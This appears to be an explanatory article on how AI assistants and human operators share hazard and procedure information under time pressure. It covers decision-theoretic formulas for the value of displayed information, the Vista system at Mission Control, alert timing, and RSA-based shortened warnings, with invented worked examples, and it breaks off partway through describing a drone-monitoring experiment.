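# How human operators and AI assistants share information in time-critical control

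## What do operators and AI assistants need to share, and why does time pressure make it hard?

Pilots, anaesthetists and control-room staff in chemical plants all work alongside computers that monitor the same aircraft, patient or process. When something goes wrong, the person and the machine usually have different information about it, and anything from a few seconds to an hour or two to combine it. Human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, has dealt with versions of this problem since the Second World War. Some of the machines are still just a warning light wired to a valve. Others now use models trained on data to estimate what has gone wrong, and some of those can answer questions in ordinary language.

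The *operator* is the person who controls the aircraft, the patient's treatment or the plant, and is responsible for the outcome. The *assistant* is a computer system that informs or advises the operator during the task. An *AI assistant* is one that uses learned or probabilistic models.

### Hazard information and procedure information

On 28 September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing out of St. Louis when a cockpit light came on, indicating that a valve in an engine's starter had stuck open. The pilots were unsure how to read the light and did not open the checklist for it. Moments later the engine fire alarm sounded. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe what happened next in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report on cockpit aids. The crew interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks,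 such as telling the flight attendants that they were going back. Accident investigators attributed the hydraulic and electrical failures that followed partly to delays in completing critical items on that checklist, including cutting off fuel to the burning engine.

The crew lacked two kinds of information. *Hazard information* is what is wrong or about to go wrong, where, and how fast it is developing. The light gave some of this, but in a form the pilots could not interpret. *Procedure information* is which steps the situation requires, in what order and under what conditions. This was in a handbook on board that nobody had opened. Mosier and colleagues make much the same distinction in the pilot's own thinking, between a "front end", in which the pilot diagnoses the problem and judges the risk and the time available, and a "back end", in which the pilot recalls, looks up or adapts a response.

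The operator can have one kind of information and the AI assistant the other, as in this invented case from a chemical plant. The pressure reading on a pipe carrying flammable solvent starts to fall. The pipe may be leaking, or the gauge may be faulty.

| | Only the assistant has it | Only the operator has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard information | More solvent is entering the pipe than leaving it; vapour could reach a heater in about 12 minutes | A technician radioed a little earlier that she was going to work on that gauge | The pressure reading is falling |
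| Procedure information | Since last month the written shutdown has a new order: heater first, then the pipe | The pipe's shut-off valve sticks, and closing it takes 5 minutes | A leak calls for a shutdown |

An operator working from the radio call alone would probably blame the gauge and carry on. The flow figures make that explanation much less likely. But the radio call also shows that a person is standing next to the leak. No sensor has detected this person, whose presence makes the hazard worse. The operator may also remember the procedure's steps in last month's order, and the assistant's plan allows no time for a valve that sticks. With half an hour to spare, the two could share everything they know, but they have much less time than that.

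### How long there is

The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment when action still helps. It varies greatly between kinds of work.

Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and warns of collisions. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, an alert that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two are closest. An instruction about vertical speed, such as to climb or descend, comes 15 to 35 seconds before. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 if the equipment reverses or strengthens an earlier instruction. At low altitude, where warnings are shortest, 5 seconds is a third of the available time. A sudden manoeuvre by either aircraft can leave even less time.

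Bleeding after an injury usually allows longer, but it can still kill within an hour. Wannberg, Lindén and colleagues (2026), in *Thoracic vascular injury remains the leading cause of death in traumatic haemorrhage*, studied 226 patients who died of blood loss at a Stockholm trauma centre between 2007 and 2023. Of these, 21% died within an hour of injury and another 40% in the second hour. Median survival was 77 minutes when the bleeding was in the chest and 127 minutes when it was in the abdomen. The median time from the emergency call to reaching hospital was 43 minutes, and the median time from arrival to the first emergency intervention, such as opening the chest, was 47 minutes. Medians do not add up exactly, but together these come to about 90 minutes, which is longer than the typical patient with fatal chest bleeding lived. The figures cover only patients who died, and exclude those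 who died at the scene, so they do not show how long a bleeding patient has on average.

For a chemical plant, engineers can calculate the figure in advance. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe the method for what the industry calls process safety time:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

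One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a distillation column that normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. The alarm sounds at 0.9 bar, which is 4.4 bar below the column's design limit of 5.3. If the pressure rose by half a bar a minute, a rate chosen here only for illustration, the operator would have just under nine minutes before it reached the limit. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three upsets in this column, and all three left far less time than that. They concluded that an alarm that relies on an operator to respond could not count as an effective layer of protection in those cases.

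A pilot gets 5 seconds and a plant operator 20 minutes, mostly because the plant operator has more to work out. The pilot receives a single instruction and has rehearsed the response. In the sequence that Akintoye and Harrow use, the plant operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and then do it, often while several explanations are still possible.

All of these figures also somewhat overstate the time available, because they run up to the harm itself (the closest approach, the death or the burst vessel), and useful action has to start earlier. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term Last Time To Decide for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. On an overloaded power line, the operator must step in early enough for the remedy to work before the hot line expands so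 far that it disconnects automatically. The time budget therefore depends on the remedy. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) notes that operators can switch a line quickly, whereas starting up a power station can take hours. In the solvent example, the vapour reaches the heater in 12 minutes and the valve takes 5 minutes to close, which leaves 7 minutes to decide. The assistant has the first figure and the operator has the second, so neither can work out the time budget without the other.

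Some of the time available to the operator also passes before any message appears. EEMUA, the engineering users' association behind the 20-to-30-minute guidance, has a separate term, alarm response time, for the interval between the process becoming abnormal and the start of the alarm. A system that waits for more data before raising an alarm will probably be right more often, but it leaves the operator less time to respond.

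### How true information can do harm

The operator has to read or listen to whatever the assistant reports, and often has to check it too. At an ordinary reading speed, a 240-word explanation takes about a minute, which is a seventh of the time available in the solvent example and longer than an entire collision warning. Checking tends to take longer. Calling the technician on the radio and waiting while she looks at the gauge might take two minutes. That may be the best use of the time, but the operator cannot do it while reading, and is probably not watching the rest of the plant during either task.

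A message can be correct and relevant to the fault and still leave the operator worse off. Qantas Flight 32 is the standard example. In November 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many systems. For more than 90 minutes, the aircraft's monitoring system presented alerts and the actions for dealing with them. As Mosier and colleagues describe it, the crew spent an inordinate amount of time on these items, and the system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. The crew arrived at a plan for landing only after they put the list aside and asked what on the aircraft still worked. They then landed successfully. The faults on the list were real, but the system's logic could not take account of the whole situation and change the list accordingly.

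Power grid operators face the same problem, but more slowly. Marot and colleagues describe control rooms with dozens of screens, where operators are overwhelmed with data and get little indication of what to do. They say one of the biases an assistant should help with is the habit of seeking information that will not affect the action. An assistant that answers every question fully could easily make that habit worse.

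Delay can also turn a correct step into a harmful one. The CRASH-2 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, on 20,211 injured patients who were bleeding heavily or at risk of it. *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients* (Roberts, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that treatment within three hours of injury reduced the risk of death from bleeding in that trial, and later treatment increased it. Delay reduces the benefit even within the first three hours. The review *Tranexamic acid for post-partum haemorrhage* cites a pooled analysis of CRASH-2 and a trial in women bleeding after childbirth, in which every 15 minutes of delay reduced the survival benefit by 10%. Advice to give tranexamic acid is therefore good in the first hour and possibly dangerous in the fourth, so an assistant that repeats it without the time of injury leaves out the most important condition.

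### Where the machine can step in

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Most later research uses this division. In the solvent example, the machine would flag the falling pressure, infer a leak from the flow figures, call for a shutdown, and close the valve.

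At each stage the machine can do a little or a lot. Mosier and colleagues give cockpit examples of both:

| Stage | Less help | More help |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A general alarm | An alert that names the system at fault |
| Interpreting it | A display that brings the readings together | A suggested diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | A set of options | A command, such as "climb, climb" |
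| Carrying it out | The machine acts once the human consents | The machine acts by itself |

Gathering and interpreting produce hazard information, and choosing an action produces procedure information. A *status display* describes the situation and leaves the choice of action to the operator, while a *command display* gives the operator an instruction.

The more of this the machine does, the less the operator has to read and work out. That saves time, but reading and working things out is also how the operator comes to understand the situation. This understanding is usually called *situation awareness*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' association, credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. The definition has three components: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means, and projecting what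 will probably happen next. For the plant operator, these would be seeing the falling pressure, recognising the leak, and expecting the vapour to drift towards the heater. An operator who sees only the words "shut down now" can act quickly without understanding any of this.

Skipping the evidence is fine as long as the assistant's instruction is right. When it is wrong, the person best placed to notice hasn't checked. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an assistant, or to wait for it, instead of checking other evidence. It can lead an operator to shut down a healthy plant because the screen shows a leak, or to ignore the smell of solvent because no alarm has sounded. Mosier and colleagues report a trade-off for checklists. Pilots who work through one by hand understand the situation better, but they have a heavy workload and sometimes skip steps or forget to return to the checklist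 after an interruption. Full automation is faster and sometimes more accurate, but it makes people less likely to catch its errors.

Time pressure makes this trade-off worse. Operators guard against automation bias by checking other evidence, but that takes time, so it is the first thing they drop when time is short. During a collision warning, they cannot check at all. EUROCONTROL states that nobody can judge during the event whether an instruction was unnecessary, and that a reliable answer comes only from the recorded data afterwards. A surgical team with an hour, or a plant operator with seven minutes, has time for some checking, and the assistant's design partly determines how much.

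### Three design choices

Designers of AI assistants for time-critical control must decide what the assistant should tell the operator, because there is always more information than the operator can absorb, and the operator already has some of it. They must also decide which information the assistant sends unasked and which it provides only on request. Researchers call these push and pull.

The next decision is what form the information should take. The assistant can report the same leak as a pressure curve, a diagnosis with a probability, or an order to shut down. These forms take different amounts of time to absorb, and they leave the operator with more or less information to work from if the assistant is mistaken.

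*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's scale for how final authority is divided between the human and the AI. The scale runs from machine-learning support of a kind already in use to a system that runs everything and in which no human can intervene. In the middle, a "cooperative" system performs tasks under a division of labour fixed beforehand, and can do so without a shared picture of the situation. The agency expects a "collaborative" system to share situation awareness with the human, because it can change that division as events unfold.

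In the solvent example, at about the seventh minute, the operator is still on the radio to the technician and the valve needs five minutes to close. The assistant may or may not have permission to start closing it. Nobody will have time to discuss that permission then, so somebody has to settle it before the plant starts up.

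## How can the value of a message be weighed against the time it takes to read?

In decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, information that takes no time or other resources to get and use never makes a sound decision-maker worse off on average, because useless facts can be ignored. But an operator with seconds to act uses up some of that time by reading. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and Matthew Barry, an engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, worked out how to subtract the loss caused by this delay from the benefit of the information. Their 1995 paper, *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, gives formulas for the value of adding an item to an operator's screen. They developed the formulas for Vista, a system that helped flight engineers at Mission Control in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Vista reasoned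 with probabilities, which makes it an early AI assistant.

The engineers looked after two large engines, which fired for manoeuvres such as entering orbit, and three banks of small thrusters, which steadied and steered the Shuttle. If a reading went wrong during an important burn, they had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it or feed the engines by another route. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy it or the whole Shuttle. Halting before the Shuttle reached its target speed could force it to ditch in the ocean or make it miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere. Because halting was not always safe, the engineers had to work out what was wrong, using a crowded screen that showed the data for all five systems at once.

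### Utility that changes with time

Horvitz and Barry start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. Their version includes the time of the action:

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

A is the action and t is the delay before the operator takes it. H is a possible state of the system, such as a leaking tank, and E is the evidence. p(H | E) is the probability of that state given the evidence, u(A, H, t) is the utility of taking action A after delay t when H is true, and Σ is the sum over all possible states. For example, the utility of giving tranexamic acid to a bleeding patient depends on t, because the drug helps in the first hour and may do harm in the fourth.

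Experts supplied the utilities for the Shuttle. One estimated how the chance of damaging an engine or destroying it in an explosion would change with delay if the crew continued the burn during a propellant failure.

### The value of revealing information

The computer at Mission Control already had all the sensor data, so it did not have to decide which measurements to take. It had to select which ones to show. Horvitz and Barry call the benefit of showing more the *expected value of revealed information*, or EVRI. Write E for the evidence the operator has seen, e for the extra item and F for the full evidence in the computer. The calculation first finds the action that looks best on E alone, A\*(E), and then works out what that action is worth given everything in F:

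V(E) = Σ p(H | F) × u(A\*(E), H)

It does the same for the action that would look best after the operator had seen e as well. EVRI is the difference:

EVRI = V(E + e) − V(E)

An invented example shows the arithmetic. During a burn, the pressure reading for a fuel tank drops. Either the tank is leaking or the sensor has failed, and the engineer can halt the burn or continue. The utilities are:

| | Tank is leaking | Sensor is at fault |
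|---|---|---|
| Halt the burn | 80 | 40 |
| Continue the burn | 0 | 100 |

Given the evidence the engineer has seen, the chance of a leak is 60%. Halting then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64, against 40 for continuing, so the engineer halts. The computer has other readings, and with all of them the chance of a leak is only 10%. Halting is then worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 and continuing is worth 90. If the engineer sees the other readings and continues, expected utility rises from 44 to 90, so the EVRI is 46. The engineer's original 64 is not used because it was calculated before the other readings were taken into account.

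EVRI is zero whenever the new information leaves the action unchanged. With these utilities, the best action switches from halting to continuing once the chance of a leak falls below three in seven, about 43%. A reading that lowers the engineer's estimate from 60% to 45% therefore has an EVRI of zero, even though it is true and relevant, because halting is still the best action. Marot and colleagues wanted an assistant to steer power grid operators away from information that would not affect their action, and EVRI is a way to quantify that criterion.

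An EVRI of zero can mislead when the assistant judges items one at a time. Suppose two independent readings would each lower the estimate from 60% to 45%. Neither would change the decision alone, so each has an EVRI of zero. Together they lower the estimate to about 31%, which leads the engineer to continue, so the pair is worth the full 46. Only a search over combinations would find the pair's value, and 20 items have more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry acknowledge that the best selection requires such a search, and suggest shortcuts such as checking single items, looking a step or two ahead, or treating related data as one block. Blocks are probably the safest shortcut when several weak signs point to the same fault.

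### Subtracting the reading time

The *net* expected value of revealing information, NEVRI, takes account of the delay. Let t(E) be the time the operator needs to review evidence E. The utilities now depend on that time:

V(E) = Σ p(H | F) × u(A\*(E), H, t(E))

NEVRI = V(E + e) − V(E)

The delay can also affect which action is best, so the calculation chooses A\* again with the later time in mind.

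Suppose the engineer would halt at once without the message and needs five seconds to read it, and each second of delay loses 2 points whatever the true state is. Continuing after five seconds is worth 90 − 10 = 80 points and halting at once is worth 44, so the message is worth 80 − 44 = 36. If each second loses 10 points, continuing is worth only 40. That is 4 points less than halting at once for the wrong reason, so the assistant should not show the message. The message breaks even when each second of delay loses 9.2 points.

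Making the message quicker to read has the same effect as slowing the emergency. If each second of delay loses 10 points, a message the engineer can absorb in two seconds has a net value of 46 − 20 = 26 points. So besides showing or hiding the full evidence, the assistant can look for a shorter form that still changes the decision. Horvitz and Barry propose a version of this that doesn't require estimating reading time. The computer finds the smallest set of evidence that supports the best action, shows it, and lets the operator call up the rest.

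### Operators who may not act on what they read

EVRI and NEVRI both assume that the operator reasons as well as the computer's best model and differs from it only in having seen less. Real operators may misread the evidence, distrust it or settle on an action before they get to it. The *expected value of displayed information*, EVDI, allows for this by replacing the single best action with a probability for each action the operator might take:

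EVDI = Σ p(A | E, e) × Σ p(H | F) × u(A, H, t(E + e)) − Σ p(A | E) × Σ p(H | F) × u(A, H, t(E))

The first sum in each half runs over actions and the second over states of the system. The term p(A | E, e) is the chance that this operator takes action A after seeing the extra item, and p(A | E) is the chance without it.

In the example, suppose the engineer would always halt without the message, but continues only 70% of the time after reading it. With a five-second delay at 2 points a second, continuing is worth 80 and halting is worth 34. The expected result with the message is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 34 = 66.2, so showing it gains 22.2 points, compared with 36 under NEVRI. Showing the message is still worthwhile if the engineer continues more than about 22% of the time after reading it. Below that, the message changes the decision too rarely to make up for the delay.

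The probabilities of action have to come from a user model, the assistant's estimate of what the operator knows and intends. Horvitz and Barry asked trainers of the flight engineers to build such models. The trainers found it easiest to start with the experts' own network of causes and symptoms, delete the distinctions a trainee would not yet know, and reassess the probabilities. The resulting model predicts what a trainee believes. Because beliefs alone don't determine actions, Horvitz and Barry tried two ways to predict actions from them. The first assumes that the trainee takes whichever action seems best to them. The second, more cautious, assumes only that the better an action seems to the trainee, the more likely they are to take it. Horvitz and Barry wanted studies of real users to check these models.

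Because only experts made live decisions about the engines, Horvitz and Barry thought EVRI the better measure for Mission Control and saw EVDI as more promising for training. EVDI takes much more work to set up, but it gives the assistant a reason to shorten a message for someone who already knows most of its contents.

### What Vista put on the screen

Two Rockwell companies and NASA's propulsion engineers built Vista together (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*). Vista-I was a prototype, and its successor, Vista-II, brought the methods into a Mission Control workstation and went into service in 1993 (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, *Vista Goes Online*).

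When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista-II listed the possible faults in order of likelihood, with a graph of the probabilities. It listed the possible actions beside the diagnosis, in order of expected utility. An engineer could therefore see the recommended action and how close the next-best action was.

To limit reading time, the layout gave each of the five systems its own panel, with versions that ranged from a short summary to a full set of readings. If the evidence pointed to a problem in the left engine, that engine's panel expanded and the panels kept their arrangement, so the engineer did not have to search. Designers chose the preferred level of detail in advance for each situation, such as a critical burn or coasting in orbit. Engineers could also open any data by hand, which limited the harm if Vista hid something they needed.

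Vista's models covered failures of the sensors as well as of the engines. Experienced engineers recognise a bad sensor by its readings, which may swing up and down in a regular wave or rise when the quantity being measured can physically only fall. Horvitz and Barry put this knowledge into Vista's Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Without it, Vista would have had to treat a falling reading as falling pressure, and could not have calculated the 10% in the example.

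Vista-II expanded its panels according to the diagnosis and preset levels of detail. The EVRI formula first appeared later, in a prototype of Vista-III, which used colour to highlight the readings most likely to matter. Highlighting is a cautious use of the theory, because a mistake distracts the operator somewhat but does not remove any data. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they do not measure whether engineers decided faster or better with it. Its years at Mission Control are therefore evidence that such a system is practical, but only weak evidence that it improves decisions.

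### Whether to interrupt now or wait

A display manager chooses what goes on a screen the operator is already watching. An alert also takes the operator away from something else. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, extended the approach to this problem, with office email as their test case. Their rule is to send an alert when its net value is above zero:

net value of alert = expected value of alert − expected cost of interruption

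The value of the alert depends on when the person would otherwise have found the message. If losses build up at a steady rate, the value is that rate multiplied by the time the alert saves. The harm from the interruption depends on what the person is doing, which the computer has to infer. The Microsoft group's model used the person's calendar, typing, mouse movements and the sound in the room to estimate the probability of activities such as concentrated writing or casual conversation.

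Suppose a tank is slowly overfilling, which does 3 points of harm a minute, and the control-room operator will next look at its screen in five minutes. An alert now would prevent 15 points of harm. It is worth sending if the operator is on routine watch and the interruption would do 8 points of harm, but not if the operator is halfway through a sequence of valve operations and the interruption would do 25. If that sequence ends in two minutes, an alert at that point would still prevent three minutes of overfilling, or 9 points of harm, and would do only 8. Waiting is slightly better than never sending the alert, and much better than sending it at once.

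Grouping messages can change the result too. If a second message is also worth 15 points, the two are worth 30. If reading both in the middle of the valve sequence would lose 28 points, the assistant should interrupt with both, although neither justifies an interruption by itself. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values this way overstates the total when the messages overlap. That is a serious limitation in an emergency, where one fault, such as a broken pipe, often sets off many alarms that give overlapping information.

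Their evidence is modest and covers only sorting messages. They trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, sorted by hand into high and low priority, and used it to estimate how much harm would come from leaving a new email unread. One of the three authors then scored 200 of his own emails for urgency, and the computer's estimates correlated with his scores at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This shows that a computer can learn one person's idea of urgency from text. It does not test the estimates of how much an interruption would disrupt the reader, and an unread email very rarely has consequences as serious as losing an engine.

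### When one message affects the next

All these formulas compare the benefits and drawbacks of a single message, but alerts also change how people treat later alerts. Suppose each minor alert gains 1 point but makes the operator one percentage point less likely to act on a later warning worth 200 points. Each minor alert then has an expected net loss of 1 point, but a rule that scores each message separately would send them all.

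In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) describe Horvitz's work on systems that share the initiative with their users as myopic. They model assistance as a sequence of turns between two decision-makers, each of whom sees only part of the situation. The best assistant maximises the user's total expected reward over the sequence. This can justify an action whose benefit comes only later, such as asking the plant operator whether anyone is working near the gauge before recommending a shutdown. The model also covers users who change their behaviour in response to the assistant. For example, an operator might learn to work around a bad alert so well that the alert appears to be helping.

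The general form of the problem is often impossible to solve exactly, even in small cases, because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of turns. Gori and colleagues expect designers to simplify it, usually by assuming that they know how the user behaves, so that only the assistant's strategy has to be worked out. Their worked examples, moving a cursor to a target and teaching foreign vocabulary, both use simulated users. Their model also assumes one user, one assistant and a well-defined task, and a control room in an emergency may meet none of these conditions.

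Looking only one step ahead may also do less harm than the criticism implies. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern and colleagues (2007) proved that, for one class of assistance problems, a simple myopic strategy does nearly as well as possible, measured against an assistant that already knows the user's goal. More elaborate versions saved people a good deal of effort in two game-like tasks and in finding folders on a computer, though errors in those tasks have minor consequences. Still, a collision warning leaves time for only one or two messages, so the assistant loses little by not planning further ahead. The long stream of alerts on Qantas Flight 32 is a much better case for planning ahead, because each item the crew dealt with left them less time for everything else.

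### Who sets the utilities?

The result of the halt-or-continue example depends heavily on numbers someone has to choose. Continuing with a leak has a utility of 0, 100 points worse than a successful burn, while halting for no reason is 60 points worse. Losing the engine therefore counts as less than twice as bad as an unnecessary halt, and many engineers would disagree. If they rated the loss ten times as bad, its utility would be −500. Continuing would then be worth 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 100 = 40, which is less than the 44 for halting. The engineer should then halt even with all the evidence, so the message that was worth 46 points would be worth nothing.

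The result is just as sensitive to the penalty for delay. With a flat penalty of 10 points a second, the message was not worth showing. But the engine keeps burning while the engineer reads, and this may do no harm unless the tank is leaking. Suppose instead that each second of delay takes 10 points off the value of halting if the tank is leaking, and nothing otherwise. The engineer reads for five seconds and continues the burn, which is still worth 90, so the message is again worth the full 46. Horvitz and Barry's formula can represent this because u depends on the state as well as on the time. A designer who uses one average penalty per second loses this distinction and gets the wrong answer.

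For the Shuttle, the experts who supplied these judgements worked for the organisation that would bear the loss. They broke utility down into parts they could estimate, such as how much of the target speed the burn achieved and how likely it was to damage an engine. Elsewhere, a designer would find it hard to learn the utilities by watching what operators do. Gori and colleagues point out that any behaviour looks optimal under some set of rewards, and usually under many. An operator who halts early may be afraid of losing the engine, or may think a leak is likely.

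Ratings are easier to collect. *Prioritizing Safety-Critical Information in the National Airspace System* (Sanders, 2026) sets out a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to rank the information that air traffic controllers receive. The plan stems from a near miss at San Francisco in July 2017. The crew of Air Canada Flight 759 had received a notice that one of the runways was closed, but they overlooked or misread it among a large number of unimportant notices, each of which made it harder to find.

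Sanders proposes that controllers rate each kind of information from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including severity of consequences, preventive value and time sensitivity. A later phase would turn the ratings into a decision tree, a set of rules or a scoring formula. A formula that simply added the scores would rank urgent messages lower, because 5 means catastrophe on the severity scale, but on the time scale 1 means that any delay is unsafe and 5 means that there is plenty of time. Another scale measures how badly the message needs redesigning, which is useful to its designers but has little to do with whether a controller should see it now.

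Most of the scales also measure how serious a message's subject is, whereas EVRI measures how much the message would improve the decision. A notice about a closed runway is serious for everyone, but it is most valuable to a crew that would otherwise try to land there. The preventive value scale comes closest to EVRI because its top score means that a harmful event is likely without the information. Of the eight scales, preventive value and time sensitivity would be the nearest substitutes for Horvitz and Barry's calculation.

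### How long does reading take?

To keep their equations simple, Horvitz and Barry treat reading time as a fixed function of the amount of information. Their method can also handle uncertain times, as they say, but an average is not enough when there is a deadline. Suppose the engineer in the example reads the message in 3 seconds four times out of five and takes 13 seconds the fifth time. The average is still 5 seconds. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by 2 points, the message is still worth 36. If instead nothing the engineer does after ten seconds has any value, the slow reading is worth zero, the expected result is 0.8 × 84 = 67.2, and the message is worth only about 23. A designer of time-critical displays therefore needs to know how long the slowest readings take, under stress and with other alarms sounding.

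Reading time probably does not rise evenly with the number of items. Horvitz and Barry cite classic experiments in which people could keep five to nine items in mind at once, but only two when there were many distractions. Past that point, an operator has to reread or misses things. In 1995 they said they needed psychologists to find out how clutter leads to delay, confusion and worse decisions, and how much it hinders people when a display keeps changing its layout. They also wanted the computer to estimate how reliable its own diagnosis was, because wrong probabilities can lead it to hide the evidence that would expose the mistake.

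The FAA plan would supply some of the missing figures. In its second phase, controllers would work through simulated traffic while receiving 3 to 5, 8 to 10 or 15 to 20 items of safety information. At least 80% of the items would require action in one condition and at most 40% in another, and some would arrive at peak workload or after the decision they were meant to inform. The simulator would log the time between each message and the controller's response, which is close to Horvitz and Barry's t(E). Observers would record messages that controllers missed and actions they should not have taken, which would help estimate p(A | E, e).

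Sanders published the plan in March 2026, before any of these studies had produced results. It covers controllers, although it was pilots who missed the runway notice. Sanders attributes this to funding, access and the limits of the research design. The third phase is meant to test whether controllers make fewer errors when a model ranks their information, but Sanders also describes it as a check under realistic conditions, with no experimental variables. Unless the FAA adds a comparison group that receives the same information unranked, it will measure reading times but not learn whether the ranking helped.

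## Can the assistant leave out what the operator already knows?

A message that only repeats what the operator knows takes time and changes nothing, so by Horvitz and Barry's formulas it is worth less than no message. People avoid such messages without calculating their value. A nurse can say "it's dropping again" to a colleague who has been watching the same patient's blood pressure, but a doctor who has just walked in needs the whole sentence. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany built an AI assistant that shortens its warnings similarly and tested whether people with only seconds to act can understand them.

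### How a listener completes a short message

The assistant uses the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how people understand more than the words literally mean. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it in three layers. The bottom layer is a listener who takes words at face value:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

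Here u is the utterance, s is a possible state of the world, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought that state was beforehand. T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The next layer is a speaker who chooses words by predicting what this listener will make of them:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

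C(u) is the effort or time the utterance takes, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. At the top is a listener who works backwards from the speaker's choice:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

The standard example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word. A listener who takes "blue" literally gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 50% each. But "circle" fits only one object, so with α at 1 and all words equally easy to say, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. No single word identifies the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time. The top-level listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%.

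The listener's expectations can reverse this result. If the listener already thought the blue circle was four times as likely as the blue square, the weights become 0.8 × 0.33 for the circle and 0.2 × 0.5 for the square, so the circle has a probability of 73%. A speaker who knows what the listener expects can therefore often use a shorter message.

### Planning several messages ahead

The basic model deals with one utterance in an unchanging world. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an operator watching four drones while new problems keep arising. Each drone has six readings, such as battery level and wind speed, and any of the 24 can become critical. The assistant can name both the drone and the problem ("drone 3, battery low"), which takes three time steps. It can name only one of them ("battery low"), which takes two, or beep, which takes one. It can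 also stay silent.

For each possible message, the planner first predicts which reading the operator will think of:

L1(p | u) = S0(u | p) × P(p) ÷ Σ S0(u | p′) × P(p′)

The reading is p, P(p) is how strongly the operator expects trouble there, and the sum runs over all the readings. S0 is a simple speaker who picks at random among the messages that fit. This speaker is equally likely to say "battery low" about any of the four batteries, so the operator can only use their expectations to tell which one is meant.

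The planner then treats this probability as the attention the operator will pay to the reading, a(p), and uses it to update b(p), the probability the operator gives to the reading's true value:

new b(p) = a(p) + (1 − a(p)) × old b(p)

The planner scores a plan by summing b(p) over the readings that are critical at each of seven steps. It searches the possible message sequences for the one with the highest score. It needs no separate penalty for length because a long message blocks the next one.

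In the preprint of their paper, Das, Duff and colleagues (2025) ran the planner on 800 simulated scenes. It scored higher than three simpler versions that lacked the user model, the planning ahead or both. In one scene with four problems, the simplest version named two in full and ended with a beep, while the planner covered three by shortening two of its alerts. But the simulated operators filled in the missing parts of shortened messages exactly as the equations predict, and the planner was given perfect information about what each operator believed and what would go wrong next.

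### One scene, two listeners

Das and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. In a version with invented numbers, drone 3's battery is running low and drone 2 is about to fly into dangerous winds. Alice's briefing covered both problems, while Bob's covered only the battery. The assistant has five steps in which to speak.

An assistant that names everything in full spends three steps on the battery alert. That leaves two steps, too few for a full warning about the wind, so Bob never hears about it. The planner shortens the first alert to "battery low", and Bob and Alice can both fill in the rest from their briefings. It then has three steps left, exactly enough to tell Bob "drone 2, wind high", though Alice needs only "wind high".

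The equations show why Bob needs the drone's number. Suppose Alice, on hearing "wind high", thinks of drone 2 with a probability of 80%, while Bob gives each drone 25%. Before the alert, Alice thought there was a 50% chance of dangerous wind at drone 2, and Bob thought there was a 10% chance. The short alert raises Alice's estimate to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, but raises Bob's only to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5%. A full alert would bring both to 100%, so the extra step of speaking the drone's number adds 10 points for Alice and 67.5 for Bob.

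### The DroneWorld experiment

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) have since run the planner's first test with people, reported in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. They recruited 120 participants online and kept 114 after checks on data quality. Each participant worked through 20 scenes of about 17 seconds in a simulation called DroneWorld. The screen showed the 24 readings as plain numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds, with no colours or flashing to attract attention. In each scene, three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click on them.

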